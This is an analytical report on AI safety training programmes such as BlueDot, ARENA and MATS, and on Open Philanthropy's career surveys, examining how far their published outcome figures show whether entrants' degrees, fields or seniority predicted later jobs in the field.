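# What AI safety training programmes' outcome reports show about the backgrounds of successful entrants

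## The programmes, their reports and what a background figure can show

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Many people enter it through training programmes outside universities. These are courses, bootcamps, fellowships and residencies, and most last a few weeks or months. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) puts the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 of the programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), estimates that at least $70 million has gone into them.

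The programmes and their funders publish figures on where alumni work, what they have published and sometimes what degrees they hold. People deciding whether to apply, or whether to finish a doctorate first, will look to those figures for advice. They need to know whether a person's background on arrival (highest degree, field of study, seniority) predicted a later job in AI safety, which the programmes call a placement, or a published paper. The figures mostly don't show this, largely because of how the programmes choose people and collect their data.

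### Four kinds of programme

Open online courses take the most people. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit that dates from 2022, says it has trained 12,000. Most of its students start with *AGI Strategy*, a free 25-hour course on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work. Over five days or five weeks, they read and write alone, then meet about eight others on Zoom with a facilitator. BlueDot asks for no particular background and tells applicants that it doesn't care about their CV. But it rejects more than half of applications, according to its *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, including some from people at prestigious institutions who wrote three words. Donors cover the cost. BlueDot has raised $35 million, and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists a grant to it of $25.6 million over three years, recommended by Open Philanthropy,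 the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

A bootcamp is full-time and much harder to get into. ARENA, in London, teaches machine-learning engineering for safety research, and its eighth round ran for five weeks in May and June 2026. Applicants took a coding test and then had an interview. ARENA received 571 applications, and its report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another, so about 5% to 6% of applications led to an offer. 27 people started and 26 finished. Coefficient Giving also supports ARENA.

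In a mentored fellowship, participants do research under an established researcher instead of following a syllabus. The best-known example is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a non-profit funded by philanthropy that accepts about 4–7% of applicants. Its autumn 2026 fellowship runs for ten weeks and gives each fellow a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Mentors volunteer their time and make the final decision on which fellows they take. Fellows range from undergraduates to senior people in industry, but MATS looks for a research record or other relevant skill, and credible references.

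Research organisations run and pay for residencies, and may well hire from them afterwards. The AI company Anthropic calls its version a fellows programme. Participants spend four months on a safety question pitched by an Anthropic researcher. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week in the United States. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers, but its call for applications doesn't include an acceptance rate. OpenAI's residency is similar, but it trains people for AI research in general. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) describes about 30 residents a year, on six-month contracts at an annual rate of $210,000.

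People often go through several of these programmes in turn. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a guide for programme organisers, has a grid of stages with BlueDot's courses near the bottom, ARENA in the middle, and MATS and Anthropic's programme at the top. One person's job can therefore count as a success for two or three programmes. Background also becomes harder to define, because for some MATS entrants the most relevant item on their CV is an earlier safety programme.

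### Where the figures come from

Published outcome figures come from surveys of alumni, from searches of public profiles, or from application records that somebody has joined to later results.

Surveys are the most common type of report. A programme asks former participants where they work, what they have published and how much the programme helped. MATS did this in the third quarter of 2025 and heard from 123 people. *Where do MATS alumni go*, which analyses their answers, warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni. ARENA instead asks participants to rate their own skills out of ten before the first day and again on the last. Everyone answers, but the ratings reflect participants' confidence and don't show whether they later got a job or published a paper.

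A researcher can search profiles without anyone's cooperation. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* draws on the LinkedIn pages of 647 people from nine fellowships. It misses alumni who never listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay suspects that people are less likely to list the less prestigious programmes. He says he used AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition, to decide which jobs were AI safety jobs. He did not test whether background was related to outcome, but he lists the link between academic field and later path among the questions that others could use the data to answer.

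The last kind of evidence compares applicants' degrees, work history, references and reviewers' scores, which a programme already holds, with a later outcome. In *MATS fellow selection*, a set of analyses of MATS's own applications, that outcome is the ratings mentors give their fellows' work. One of these analyses, *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations*, covers 59 fellows from a single cohort and tests whether the kind of person who wrote an applicant's reference helps predict mentor ratings beyond what the reviewers' scores predict. This is the best material for the question because the background data predates the outcome and doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but only people who got in have a mentor rating.

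Where a figure appears can also matter. Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs, a research programme in London, gave its placement rate only in recruitment posts, and that the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for policy work in Europe, gave its rate only in an appeal for donations. Neither had published an impact report.

### Composition and success rate

Suppose a programme has trained 100 fellows, 20 of whom hold a PhD. Forty of the 100 later succeed by the programme's own definition, and 10 of those 40 hold a PhD.

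| | Fellows | Succeeded | Did not succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| No PhD | 80 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |

The programme could truthfully announce that only 25% of its successful alumni have a PhD, even though fellows with a PhD were more likely to succeed. The 25% is a composition, the share of a group (here the successes) that has a given background. The success rate is the share of people with a given background who succeed, and in this example it is 50% for PhD holders and 37.5% for everybody else. A reader who saw only the composition might conclude that a PhD isn't much use.

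The composition came out low because few PhD holders entered in the first place. With the right extra numbers one can get from one figure to the other. Multiply the group's share of the successes by the overall success rate, then divide by the group's share of the entrants:

success rate = (0.25 × 0.40) / 0.20 = 0.50

A reader can compare the two shares without knowing the overall success rate. PhD holders are 20% of entrants and 25% of successes, so their success rate was 1.25 times the average. The 25% alone doesn't show whether they did better or worse than average. If next year's intake were half PhD holders and nothing else changed, their share of the successes would rise to 57%, and a careless reader would conclude that doctorates had started to matter.

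Even when a report gives complete figures, small groups make comparisons unreliable. The gap of 12.5 percentage points in the table is based on only 20 people with PhDs and 80 without. A standard 95% interval for the gap runs from about 12 points in favour of those without a PhD to about 37 points in favour of those with one. If three fewer PhD holders had found jobs, the group without PhDs would have had the higher rate. Many cohorts have fewer than a hundred people, and splitting them further by field or years of work leaves only a handful in each group.

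### Who answers the survey

The table assumes that outcomes are known for all 100 fellows, but a survey covers only those who reply. The response rate is the share of people asked who replied, and Thomas-Walters found that only two of her 17 programmes published one for the survey behind their outcome claims. MATS has published a rate of 46% for one of its alumni surveys. At that rate, a survey of 100 alumni would get 46 replies. If 30 of those 46 reported a job in AI safety, the survey's success rate would be 65%, but the true number of alumni in such jobs could be anything from 30, if none of the other 54 had one, to 84, if they all did.

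Non-response is unlikely to be random, since people who got the job they wanted have more reason to reply. If this were the only problem, the comparison between backgrounds would still be roughly right. If every successful fellow in the invented example replies, along with half of the others, the survey gives a success rate of 67% for PhD holders and 55% for the rest. Both numbers are too high, but their order is right.

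The comparison between backgrounds also goes wrong when the chance of replying depends on background as well as outcome. Suppose the PhD holders who found no safety job went back to universities, stayed in touch and all replied, while only 10 of the 50 unsuccessful software engineers and recent graduates did. The survey would then show a success rate of 50% for PhD holders (10 of 20) and 75% for the rest (30 of 40). The true rate for the rest is 37.5% (30 of 80), so the survey reverses the order, even though 60% of alumni replied, a higher share than MATS achieved. Readers could detect this problem from response rates for each background, but not from a single overall rate.

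### Rejected applicants and the counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the programme. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators compare participants with similar people who didn't take part. Rejected applicants are an obvious comparison group for selective programmes, but Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 had published a comparison with them or with any other group. Programmes that address the counterfactual at all ask participants to guess it.

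Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's safety course, described the difficulty as "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". This can affect a background figure, as a comparison between the 100 fellows and 100 invented applicants who just missed out shows. Suppose that these applicants also include 20 with a PhD and 80 without, and that 9 of the PhD holders and 12 of the others succeed anyway. The programme then raised the number of successes from 9 to 10 among PhD holders and from 12 to 30 among the rest. PhD holders had the higher success rate but gained very little from taking part, so an admissions team that selected for success rate would favour the group the programme helped least.

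Data on rejected applicants also matter for reasons other than measuring the programme's effect, because selection distorts comparisons between backgrounds. Someone who gets into a fellowship without a PhD probably had something else to show, such as a strong paper or a glowing reference. A comparison among fellows therefore sets PhD holders against unusually strong people without PhDs. If the two groups do equally well, that is weak evidence of how PhD holders compare with others in the wider pool of applicants.

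Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above a programme's admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be much alike, so a jump in later outcomes at the cutoff can be attributed to the programme. Her main outcome would be whether each person was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, and her secondary outcome would be publications. An outsider can check both. She cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior colleagues as evidence that scores near the cutoff are mostly noise. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Most cohorts are too small for a programme to use the design alone, so programmes would have to pool their records, with applicants' consent or some other legal basis. The design also measures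 the effect only on borderline applicants, so if most of a programme's value comes from two or three exceptional fellows who were never near the cutoff, the design would miss it.

Ryan Kidd of MATS objected on other grounds. He said MATS exists mainly to get people into safety careers as fast as possible and doesn't aim to be the only reason they get there. On that view, a fellow who would have found the same job a year later still counts as a gain, and the relevant comparison is time to first job. Thomas-Walters accepts that speed is worth paying for, but only if the employer would not otherwise have filled the job with somebody equally good, a condition few programmes consider. Żurek's review casts doubt on whether junior research jobs meet this condition, since the shortage she describes is of senior people who can supervise junior researchers.

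Success rates from a survey with a high response rate, or from a full set of records, can show whether PhD holders found jobs more often than other fellows. This is a question of prediction, so it needs no counterfactual. A person deciding whether to spend five years on a doctorate needs to know whether they would do better with the degree than if they spent those years on something else. Even a programme that followed up every applicant it rejected could not show this, because applicants either have the degree or do not when they apply.

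## A funder's career surveys of 2020 and 2023

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed a couple of hundred people in the autumn of 2020, before MATS or BlueDot existed. It asked about their degrees and what had drawn them into the work it most wanted done, so that it could fund more of whatever had helped. It ran a similar survey in 2023. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) gives the education figures from the first survey. The published results of the second cover only the influences people named, and they came out three years late.

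### How people got onto the list

Only the 242 people Open Philanthropy invited could take its 2020 survey. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, most were people whom the funder's staff or advisers already knew and expected to have careers of unusually high value to the world. Rose worked at Open Philanthropy and ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led its grants for building up the effective altruism (EA) community. Effective altruism is the attempt to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and it was then a common way into AI safety.

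Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in several fields, including technical AI safety, biosecurity and community-building, to suggest names. Zabel then assessed the suggestions using her own judgement and a few more opinions. Advisers were meant to suggest only people they would be willing to help for at least a few hours a year. They also had to be willing, hypothetically, to give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent the person from being permanently barred from the field. Open Philanthropy expected advisers to interpret this test very differently from one another, which seems hard to avoid.

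Invitees also had to be doing, or interested in, what the funder called longtermist priority work, a loose term for whatever its staff thought mattered most for the long-run future. The funder's opinion of them had to have improved since mid-2017. The survey excluded strong researchers whom none of the advisers had met. The funder acknowledged possible bias because some advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about.

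Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) replied. Each could claim $200 for a form that probably took around three hours. The response rate was far higher than the 46% MATS got from one of its alumni surveys, and it removes most of the worry about missing answers. If all 217 answered the question about degrees, between 35% and 45% of the people invited held or were pursuing a doctorate, whatever the other 25 would have answered. The main uncertainty comes from who was invited.

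### Degrees, universities and subjects

Rose reports the following, with two outside comparisons. STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) here includes biology and computer science but not economics. The "by weight" column weights respondents by how valuable the funder thought their careers would be.

| | By number | By weight | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held or were pursuing a doctorate | 39% | not stated | none |
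| Studied at a top-15 university, any level | 61% | similar | none |
| Studied at a top-15 university, undergraduate only | 44% | 44% | about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey |
| Studied a STEM subject, any level | 68% | 75% | 60–70% in the 2019 EA Survey; about 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015 |

The 39% doctorate figure includes both people who had finished a doctorate and people who were partway through one. Respondents first heard of effective altruism at age 20 on average, and the average year was 2015, so a typical respondent was about 25 when surveyed. Many people that age are partway through a doctorate they may not finish, and others will start one later. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many respondents eventually earned a doctorate.

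The top-15 list is an average of two world rankings, QS and Times Higher Education. Adding the University of California, Berkeley, the most plausible change to the list, would raise the 61% to 66%. Oxford's popularity among graduate students is probably partly due to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, two research centres there that worked on the questions Open Philanthropy was funding. Some respondents may well have gone to Oxford because they already wanted this career.

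None of these figures is for AI safety alone. Rose sorted respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to aim for, using their written career plans and what the funder already knew about them. Three of the groups cover AI work: technical work, policy, and a miscellaneous group that includes AI forecasters and staff of AI companies who fit neither of the others. Other groups cover general policy, community-building and several kinds of research. About 15% of respondents had a clear interest or experience in two or more areas, and Rose had to pick one for each of them, a choice that was often debatable. Rose put many more in a group for people with unclear plans, partly because the respondents were so young.

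The education figures cover all 217 people together, without a breakdown by kind of work. A biosecurity researcher with a doctorate in virology counts towards the 39% with doctorates, so the share among people going into AI safety could be well above or below that figure.

### Comparing the respondents with others

The EA Survey is a questionnaire run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It is open to far more people, and its 2020 edition had about ten times as many respondents as the funder's. If it stands in for the pool from which Open Philanthropy's advisers drew their names, a rough calculation is possible. People with an undergraduate degree from a top-15 university made up 15% of that pool and 44% of the funder's respondents, so they appeared almost three times as often as their numbers would predict. Everyone else went from 85% to 56%. The first group was therefore about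 four and a half times as likely as the second to end up on the funder's list:

(0.44 / 0.15) / (0.56 / 0.85) ≈ 4.5

The same calculation shows almost no difference for STEM, because 68% is within the EA Survey's range of 60% to 70%. So among people already interested in effective altruism, being on the list was associated with where someone studied but hardly at all with what they studied.

This is the closest the 2020 survey comes to a success rate, and success here means that somebody in the funder's circle had noticed a person and thought well of them. The EA Survey is also a doubtful stand-in for the pool, because it includes many people who work on global poverty or animal welfare and never wanted the careers Open Philanthropy was looking for.

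A degree from one of these universities may also have helped people enter the field mainly through the people they met there. According to Rose, student effective altruism groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received between 40% and 55% of all the credit that respondents gave to local and student groups. A student at one of those universities was more likely to meet people who took these ideas seriously, and perhaps someone who knew one of the advisers.

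The figures for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) don't fit that account so well. Rose found that 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, against 8% each at Oxford and Cambridge. MIT has about 4,500 undergraduates, while Oxford and Cambridge have about 12,000 each, so MIT had more than twice as many respondents per student. Yet its student group received so little credit that Rose named MIT as a place where a group might do much more. Perhaps the explanation is MIT's concentration of technical students, or perhaps the advisers knew more people in Boston. Rose noticed that Oxford and Cambridge are much further ahead of MIT in the EA Survey, and suggested selectivity, the funder's acquaintances and its focus on the long-run future as possible causes, but wasn't sure how any of them would work. The MIT figure is based on only about 15 people.

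The Harvard comparison is weaker still. Rose described it as the product of ten minutes' research. It compares people who had studied a STEM subject at any level with undergraduates majoring in one. Anyone with two degrees therefore has two chances to be counted as having studied STEM, which explains some of the gap between 68% and 45%.

### Why the survey has no success rate

Open Philanthropy chose its respondents because it already rated them highly, so everyone in the data is a success by the funder's definition, or at least a promising beginner. The education figures therefore describe the make-up of this group, with no comparison group of people who tried and failed. Rose acknowledges this, calling the results "primarily data about success stories" that capture very little about people who started on this path and then left it.

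Since nobody counted the people who set out, the 39% is consistent with doctorate holders and students having done better than average, or worse.

### Weighting by the value of a career

The weighted figures do not treat all 217 respondents as equal successes, but the weights are the funder's own estimates. Open Philanthropy gave each person a number for the expected altruistic value of their career, so that two people with a weight of 50 should together be as valuable as one with a weight of 100. Staff extracted each person's basic CV and career plans from the survey answers. One adviser then used these and colleagues' comments to weight all 217, mostly without knowing them well. Other advisers put in their own numbers where they disagreed, and the funder averaged the results. It has kept the individual weights private.

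The share with a STEM background rises from 68% by number to 75% by weight. That means the average STEM respondent had a weight about 1.4 times that of the average respondent without one:

(0.75 / 0.68) / (0.25 / 0.32) ≈ 1.4

This may not show that STEM people go on to do more valuable work, because the weights are guesses about the future made by people who had seen the CVs. An adviser who believed that technical people matter more would have given them higher weights, so the result may partly reflect that belief.

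Weighting did not raise the share of people from top-15 universities. For undergraduate degrees the share was 44% with or without weighting, and the overall share also stayed about the same. This is partial evidence that the advisers weren't simply rewarding impressive CVs. They gave no extra credit for a famous university, at least among people who had already passed the first selection. They preferred something that goes with a technical subject.

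The most likely explanation is the kind of job respondents had. OpenAI's employees tended to get high weights, and an AI company hires mostly people with technical degrees. An adviser who thought AI was the most important problem, and OpenAI an important place to work on it, would have raised the STEM share without considering anyone's degree. The survey preceded the departure of a group of OpenAI staff to found Anthropic, and some advisers might have weighted the same people differently a year later. Comparing STEM and other respondents in the same kind of work would help separate the two explanations, but Rose doesn't give such a comparison.

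A handful of people could also account for the whole difference. Most weights were below 100, but a few were much larger. As an invented example, suppose that 148 respondents had a STEM background and 69 did not, and that everyone had a weight of 50 except for three STEM respondents, who had 1,000. The STEM share by weight would then be 75%, as in the real data, although the other 145 STEM respondents had the same weight as the non-STEM respondents. Open Philanthropy reran its analysis without the roughly 30% of respondents who had weights of 25 or less, and the main results barely changed. That check removed the people the advisers knew least about but kept the few with very large weights. The funder did no significance testing, and a standard test wouldn't have helped much with weights this uneven.

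Seniority has a similar problem. People who had done this work for longer tended to get higher weights, because they had had time to do something impressive and the advisers were more cautious about newcomers. A finding that experienced people have higher weights would mostly reflect how the advisers set the weights.

The 75% is therefore mainly evidence about the raters and the kinds of work they valued in 2020. A follow-up could turn it into evidence about background. The survey was not anonymous to the funder, so Coefficient Giving has the names, degrees and weights of 217 people and could now look up what each of them is doing. Even a modest relationship between the 2020 weights and jobs in 2026 would show that the advisers' judgements had some predictive value. The funder could then test whether a doctorate or a technical degree predicted those jobs after accounting for the weights.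 The result would still apply only to people who had impressed the advisers.

### The 2023 survey

The 2023 survey had 329 respondents. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, says the two surveys covered people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and at policy and research organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds capacity-building, which means bringing more people into the field and training them.

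The team asked respondents to name, without a list to choose from, the four influences that had mattered most to their careers. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The table gives the most common answers and the training programmes.

| Influence | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation | 66 | 20% |
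| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk and reasoning | 37 | 11% |
| MLAB or REMIX, bootcamps run by Redwood Research | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS, as MATS was then called | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online, later a BlueDot course | 5 | 2% |

Few respondents mentioned the training programmes. The last three rows total 18 mentions, or at most about 5% of respondents, while Yudkowsky's essays got twice as many. The main reason is probably timing, since Bergal says the survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and had few alumni. Six of the 329 respondents mentioned MATS, but this doesn't measure how well it worked for participants, because Bergal doesn't say how many respondents had taken part.

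The published account of the 2023 survey gives no response rate and no figures on degrees, fields of study or years of work. The survey's question about influences would also have revealed little about education. In 2020, the funder asked people what had set them apart from others with similar abilities and a similar start in life, and told them to leave out things like going to university if most of their peers had done the same. If the 2023 wording was similar, respondents whose degrees had been essential might have had no reason to mention them.

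A personal story that Bergal collected for the 2026 article shows how this can happen. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. To prepare for AI safety work, he studied cognitive science and computer science, took a master's in machine learning and began a doctorate. He paused the doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, he named people who encouraged him, personal grants, MATS and the funders who backed his organisation. He didn't mention his degrees, which an employer reading his CV in 2023 might have considered most important.

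Bergal gives nine such stories. Two of the nine people had begun doctorates, Hobbhahn in machine learning and Ryan Kidd of MATS in physics, and at least five had been students at Cambridge, Oxford or Harvard. Three took time off from their studies to try working in the field. Bergal couldn't share the survey answers, so she instead asked some people she thought were doing high-impact work for their stories, which she says are to some extent cherry-picked.

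### The funder's interest in the answer

Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and the organisations it has funded include MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. The team ran the surveys partly to evaluate its own grants, and the 2026 article argues that more people should go into capacity-building. The finding that 60% of people credit programmes the team funds is convenient, since it reflects well on the grants and supports the article's argument.

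In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents rated a list of 34 influences that it had drawn up, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. The funder advised readers to mostly ignore its high ranking, since respondents knew who was asking and may have given it credit for other things on the list that it had paid for. The 60% comes from an unprompted question, which is the better kind, but those respondents also knew who was running the survey, and Bergal warns that this may have brought the funder's grantees to mind.

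The larger problem is that, according to Bergal, Coefficient Giving found its respondents ad hoc and partly through organisations that do capacity-building themselves. An organisation asked to suggest promising people will think first of those who came through its own programmes, and these are the people most likely to name it among their top four influences. The team says it tries to correct for such effects when it uses the data, but the published 60% is uncorrected.

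People who cite the figure tend to leave out its caveats. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives it as "over 60%" of several hundred people in the field, without mentioning how the funder found them. 80,000 Hours was the second most common answer in the survey, and Open Philanthropy recommended a £4,408,000 grant to it for general support, following earlier support in January 2023. 80,000 Hours also thanks Bergal, among others, for comments on drafts of the guide.

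The 2020 education figures don't have a comparable problem, since the number of doctorates among respondents made no grant look better or worse. Their weakness is in who was invited to respond, and they are also old. Bergal says that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, while newcomers now often meet the subject directly. Both surveys mostly describe people who took the older route, before the large courses and fellowships began to take in newcomers.

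## Courses and bootcamps, from the BlueDot intake of 2022

BlueDot's 2022 course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, was one of the first large courses for newcomers. About two years later, BlueDot Impact counted how many of the people it had offered places to were working on AI safety. This gives a success rate for the whole intake, which neither of Open Philanthropy's surveys could provide. BlueDot also reported one fact about people's backgrounds, whether they had said when applying that they wanted a career in the field.

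### The 342 people offered a place

In 2022, BlueDot made offers to 342 of its 450 applicants (76%). The application form asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. From the answers, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety.

BlueDot checked the LinkedIn pages, websites and blog posts of the 342 for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. It concluded that 123 of the 342 were working on AI safety more or less full-time. BlueDot reports this as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.

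That slip hardly matters. The larger problem is that the 342 are people who received an offer, and BlueDot admits that in 2022 it did not know who was attending or doing the reading. The 123 people it calls graduates may therefore include some who came to one session and left. This is a serious problem for crediting the course with their careers, but a much smaller one for studying who succeeds, because the denominator includes everyone who was offered a place.

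The count could be too high or too low. BlueDot would probably have counted someone who ignored the survey and had little online presence as not working on AI safety. It might also have read LinkedIn pages generously and included people whose jobs were only loosely connected to the field. BlueDot doesn't say how many people answered the survey or how it settled doubtful cases.

The figures allow one comparison by background. BlueDot subtracts the 18 people who already worked on AI safety from the 123 doing so two years later, and treats the other 105 as newcomers to the field. This implies that all 18 were still in it, a success rate of 100%, against 32% (105 of 324) for everyone else. BlueDot may have done the subtraction without checking on the 18, but a large gap is no surprise, since they already worked in the field.

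### Declared intention

BlueDot divided the 105 newcomers by what they had written in their applications. Eighty-five (81%) had wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, either because they intended to do something else or because they hadn't done any career planning.

Of the people who ended up working on AI safety, 81% had said they wanted to. This doesn't show that people who say so are about four times as likely to end up doing it, because BlueDot doesn't report how many of all 324 people had declared the intention. The table shows what the same 85 and 20 would mean for different values of that number.

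| Declared the intention (of 324) | Success rate if declared | Success rate if not |
|---|---|---|
| 162 (50%) | 52% | 12% |
| 227 (70%) | 37% | 21% |
| 262 (81%) | 32% | 32% |
| 292 (90%) | 29% | 63% |

If 81% of the whole group had declared the intention, it predicted nothing. If more than 81% had, people without the intention did better.

It is unclear which row is closest to the truth. People rarely apply for a course on AI alignment without some interest in it, and an application form that asks about career plans gives them a reason to sound keen. Both would push the share up. But the 85 had plans as well as interest, and many applicants to an introductory course presumably had no plans. The true share was probably below 81%, in which case intention did predict success. How strongly it did so is unclear, since the gap is 17 points in the 70% row and 40 points in the 50% row.

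Hindsight is another problem, because BlueDot sorted the 105 people who succeeded, apparently after it knew that they had. A reader who knows that an applicant now works at a safety organisation may well see a plan in a vague sentence expressing curiosity about AI policy. A fair test would have someone who didn't know the outcomes read all 324 applications. BlueDot has the forms, so this would probably take a few days.

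BlueDot split the group to estimate how much difference the course had made. It believes that most of the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, although in its conclusion it makes this claim about all 20. It credits the course with getting the other 85 into useful jobs sooner.

### What BlueDot left out

BlueDot had a CV or LinkedIn profile for everyone it admitted, but its study gives no figures on degrees, fields of study or years of work for either the 342 or the 123. Those figures would have been useful because the 2022 intake suits the question better than most later groups do. Three-quarters of applicants got in, so those admitted were probably not very different from the people who applied. That can't be assumed of a fellowship that takes one applicant in twenty.

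The group was also fairly large. If 70 of the 324 had held or been pursuing a doctorate, the comparison between their success rate and everyone else's would have had a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That is too wide to detect a small advantage, but narrow enough to show whether a doctorate made a big difference.

Later rounds were probably more selective. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) lists what BlueDot paid for its advertisements. On LinkedIn, each application cost £75.83 and each accepted application £227.59, so BlueDot accepted one in three of the people who applied through those advertisements. For Twitter, the figure was about 40%. Applicants who come through advertisements may be weaker than those who hear about a course from friends, so the overall acceptance rate could have been higher.

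Jones explains why BlueDot didn't simply repeat the 2022 count. BlueDot would ideally measure whether its graduates were having a good effect on the world and how much the course had contributed, but this is very difficult, and people often need more training before they can have much effect. It therefore tracks attendance, participants' ratings of the readings, and the number and quality of the projects they submit. On the June 2024 course, half of participants submitted a project and judges rated 56% of the projects high-quality, so 28% of participants produced high-quality work, up from 15% on the previous course.

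These ratings would be convenient to compare with participants' backgrounds, because they arrive within months and BlueDot already has the application forms, but Jones doesn't make the comparison. He says that participants often struggle with critical thinking, clear writing and telling good research ideas from bad ones. BlueDot had considered admitting only people who were already strong in all of these, which would have left relatively few applicants to choose from. He doesn't say whether those few tended to have research degrees.

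### The claim that 25% find impactful roles

BlueDot's website now makes a bolder claim, that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months" of completing a course. The claim is undated, and Thomas-Walters pointed out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that it also lacks a definition of an impactful role, a denominator and a method.

The 25% is lower than the 36% from 2022, but the difference doesn't show that BlueDot's students are doing worse. The earlier figure covers about two years and counts everyone offered a place, including people who already worked in the field. The new one covers six months and counts only graduates. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity and AI governance, so an impactful role may be unrelated to technical AI safety, and it might be a place on a fellowship.

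The figure could change a lot depending on whom BlueDot counts as a graduate. If only people who submitted a project counted, half of the June 2024 participants would qualify. A 25% success rate among that half would be 12.5% of all participants, plus anyone in the other half who succeeded.

BlueDot's other statements are hard to reconcile with the 25%. In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot said it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 of them, or 20%, now worked in high-impact jobs. The page for its 30-hour course, *Technical AI Safety*, gives a figure of more than 10,000 people trained, "with 100s now working on making AI go well", which is less than 10%. A 25% rate among 10,000 alumni would mean 2,500 people in such roles, and BlueDot says that only a few thousand people in the world do this work. The 25% probably describes a smaller group, perhaps recent graduates or those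 who answered a survey.

On the course page, BlueDot also says it wants software engineers, people at or just out of a top university, and researchers with a background in machine learning, computer science or mathematics. It says that many alumni have moved from industry into safety jobs, but not how many tried. If BlueDot already groups its students this way, it could publish a success rate for each group, which would be more useful to an engineer deciding whether to apply than the list of famous employers at the top of the page.

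### ARENA's five cohorts

ARENA, the London bootcamp, publishes more about its participants' backgrounds. Its reports on the last five rounds each give the number of participants who held or were pursuing a doctorate. It also surveyed participants on the last day about their job prospects.

| Round | Participants | Held or pursuing a PhD | Already working on AI safety | AI safety position confirmed by the end |
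|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0, autumn 2024 | 33 | 4 | not stated | 4 |
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | 28 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | 27 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | 29 | 7 | 3 | none reported |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 12 | 8 | 6 |

Participants' backgrounds changed a good deal between 2024 and 2026. In the 2024 round, 55% of participants had a bachelor's as their highest degree, and ten of the 33 had more than four years' experience as software engineers. In the summer 2026 round, only four of the 26 had at least a year of professional software engineering experience, while 12 were at doctoral level, eight at master's level and six at bachelor's level. Their subjects included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics.

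The change wasn't steady, and ARENA doesn't seem to have planned all of it. ARENA described the jump in doctorates in spring 2025 as "not a deliberate choice", and thought it might have come from favouring applicants who had engaged seriously with AI safety. In the same report, ARENA also said it had chosen more experienced people on average. In the next round, current undergraduates did unusually well in selection, and four got in. The youngest participant was 18 and the oldest 53. ARENA told future applicants that they needn't see a lack of academic seniority as a barrier.

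That advice is encouraging, but outsiders can't check it because ARENA doesn't publish the degrees of its several hundred applicants per round. Four of the 27 participants were undergraduates, which would be a 20% acceptance rate if 20 undergraduates had applied but under 3% if 150 had.

Doctoral-level participants made up 43% of ARENA rounds 5.0 and 8.0, the two rounds with the most of them, and 26% of all participants in those rounds finished with a confirmed position. In the other three rounds in the table, the figures were 20% and 9%. Doctorates may not explain the difference, because rounds 5.0 and 8.0 also had by far the most people who were already working on AI safety or, in 8.0, had just finished another safety programme. These people may account for most of the confirmed positions, whatever their degrees. ARENA doesn't report how many of the people with offers had doctorates or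 had worked in the field before.

Most of those positions also predate the course. ARENA says that most of the eight people in round 5.0 already had their offers when they arrived, and that some came because the material would help them in the job. In round 8.0, all six already had their offers. These offers are part of the entrants' backgrounds rather than outcomes of the bootcamp. Some of the offers in round 5.0 were for PhD places, and ARENA also counted people who were continuing work they already did. A participant halfway through a PhD on AI safety could therefore appear in both the PhD column and the jobs column for the same PhD.

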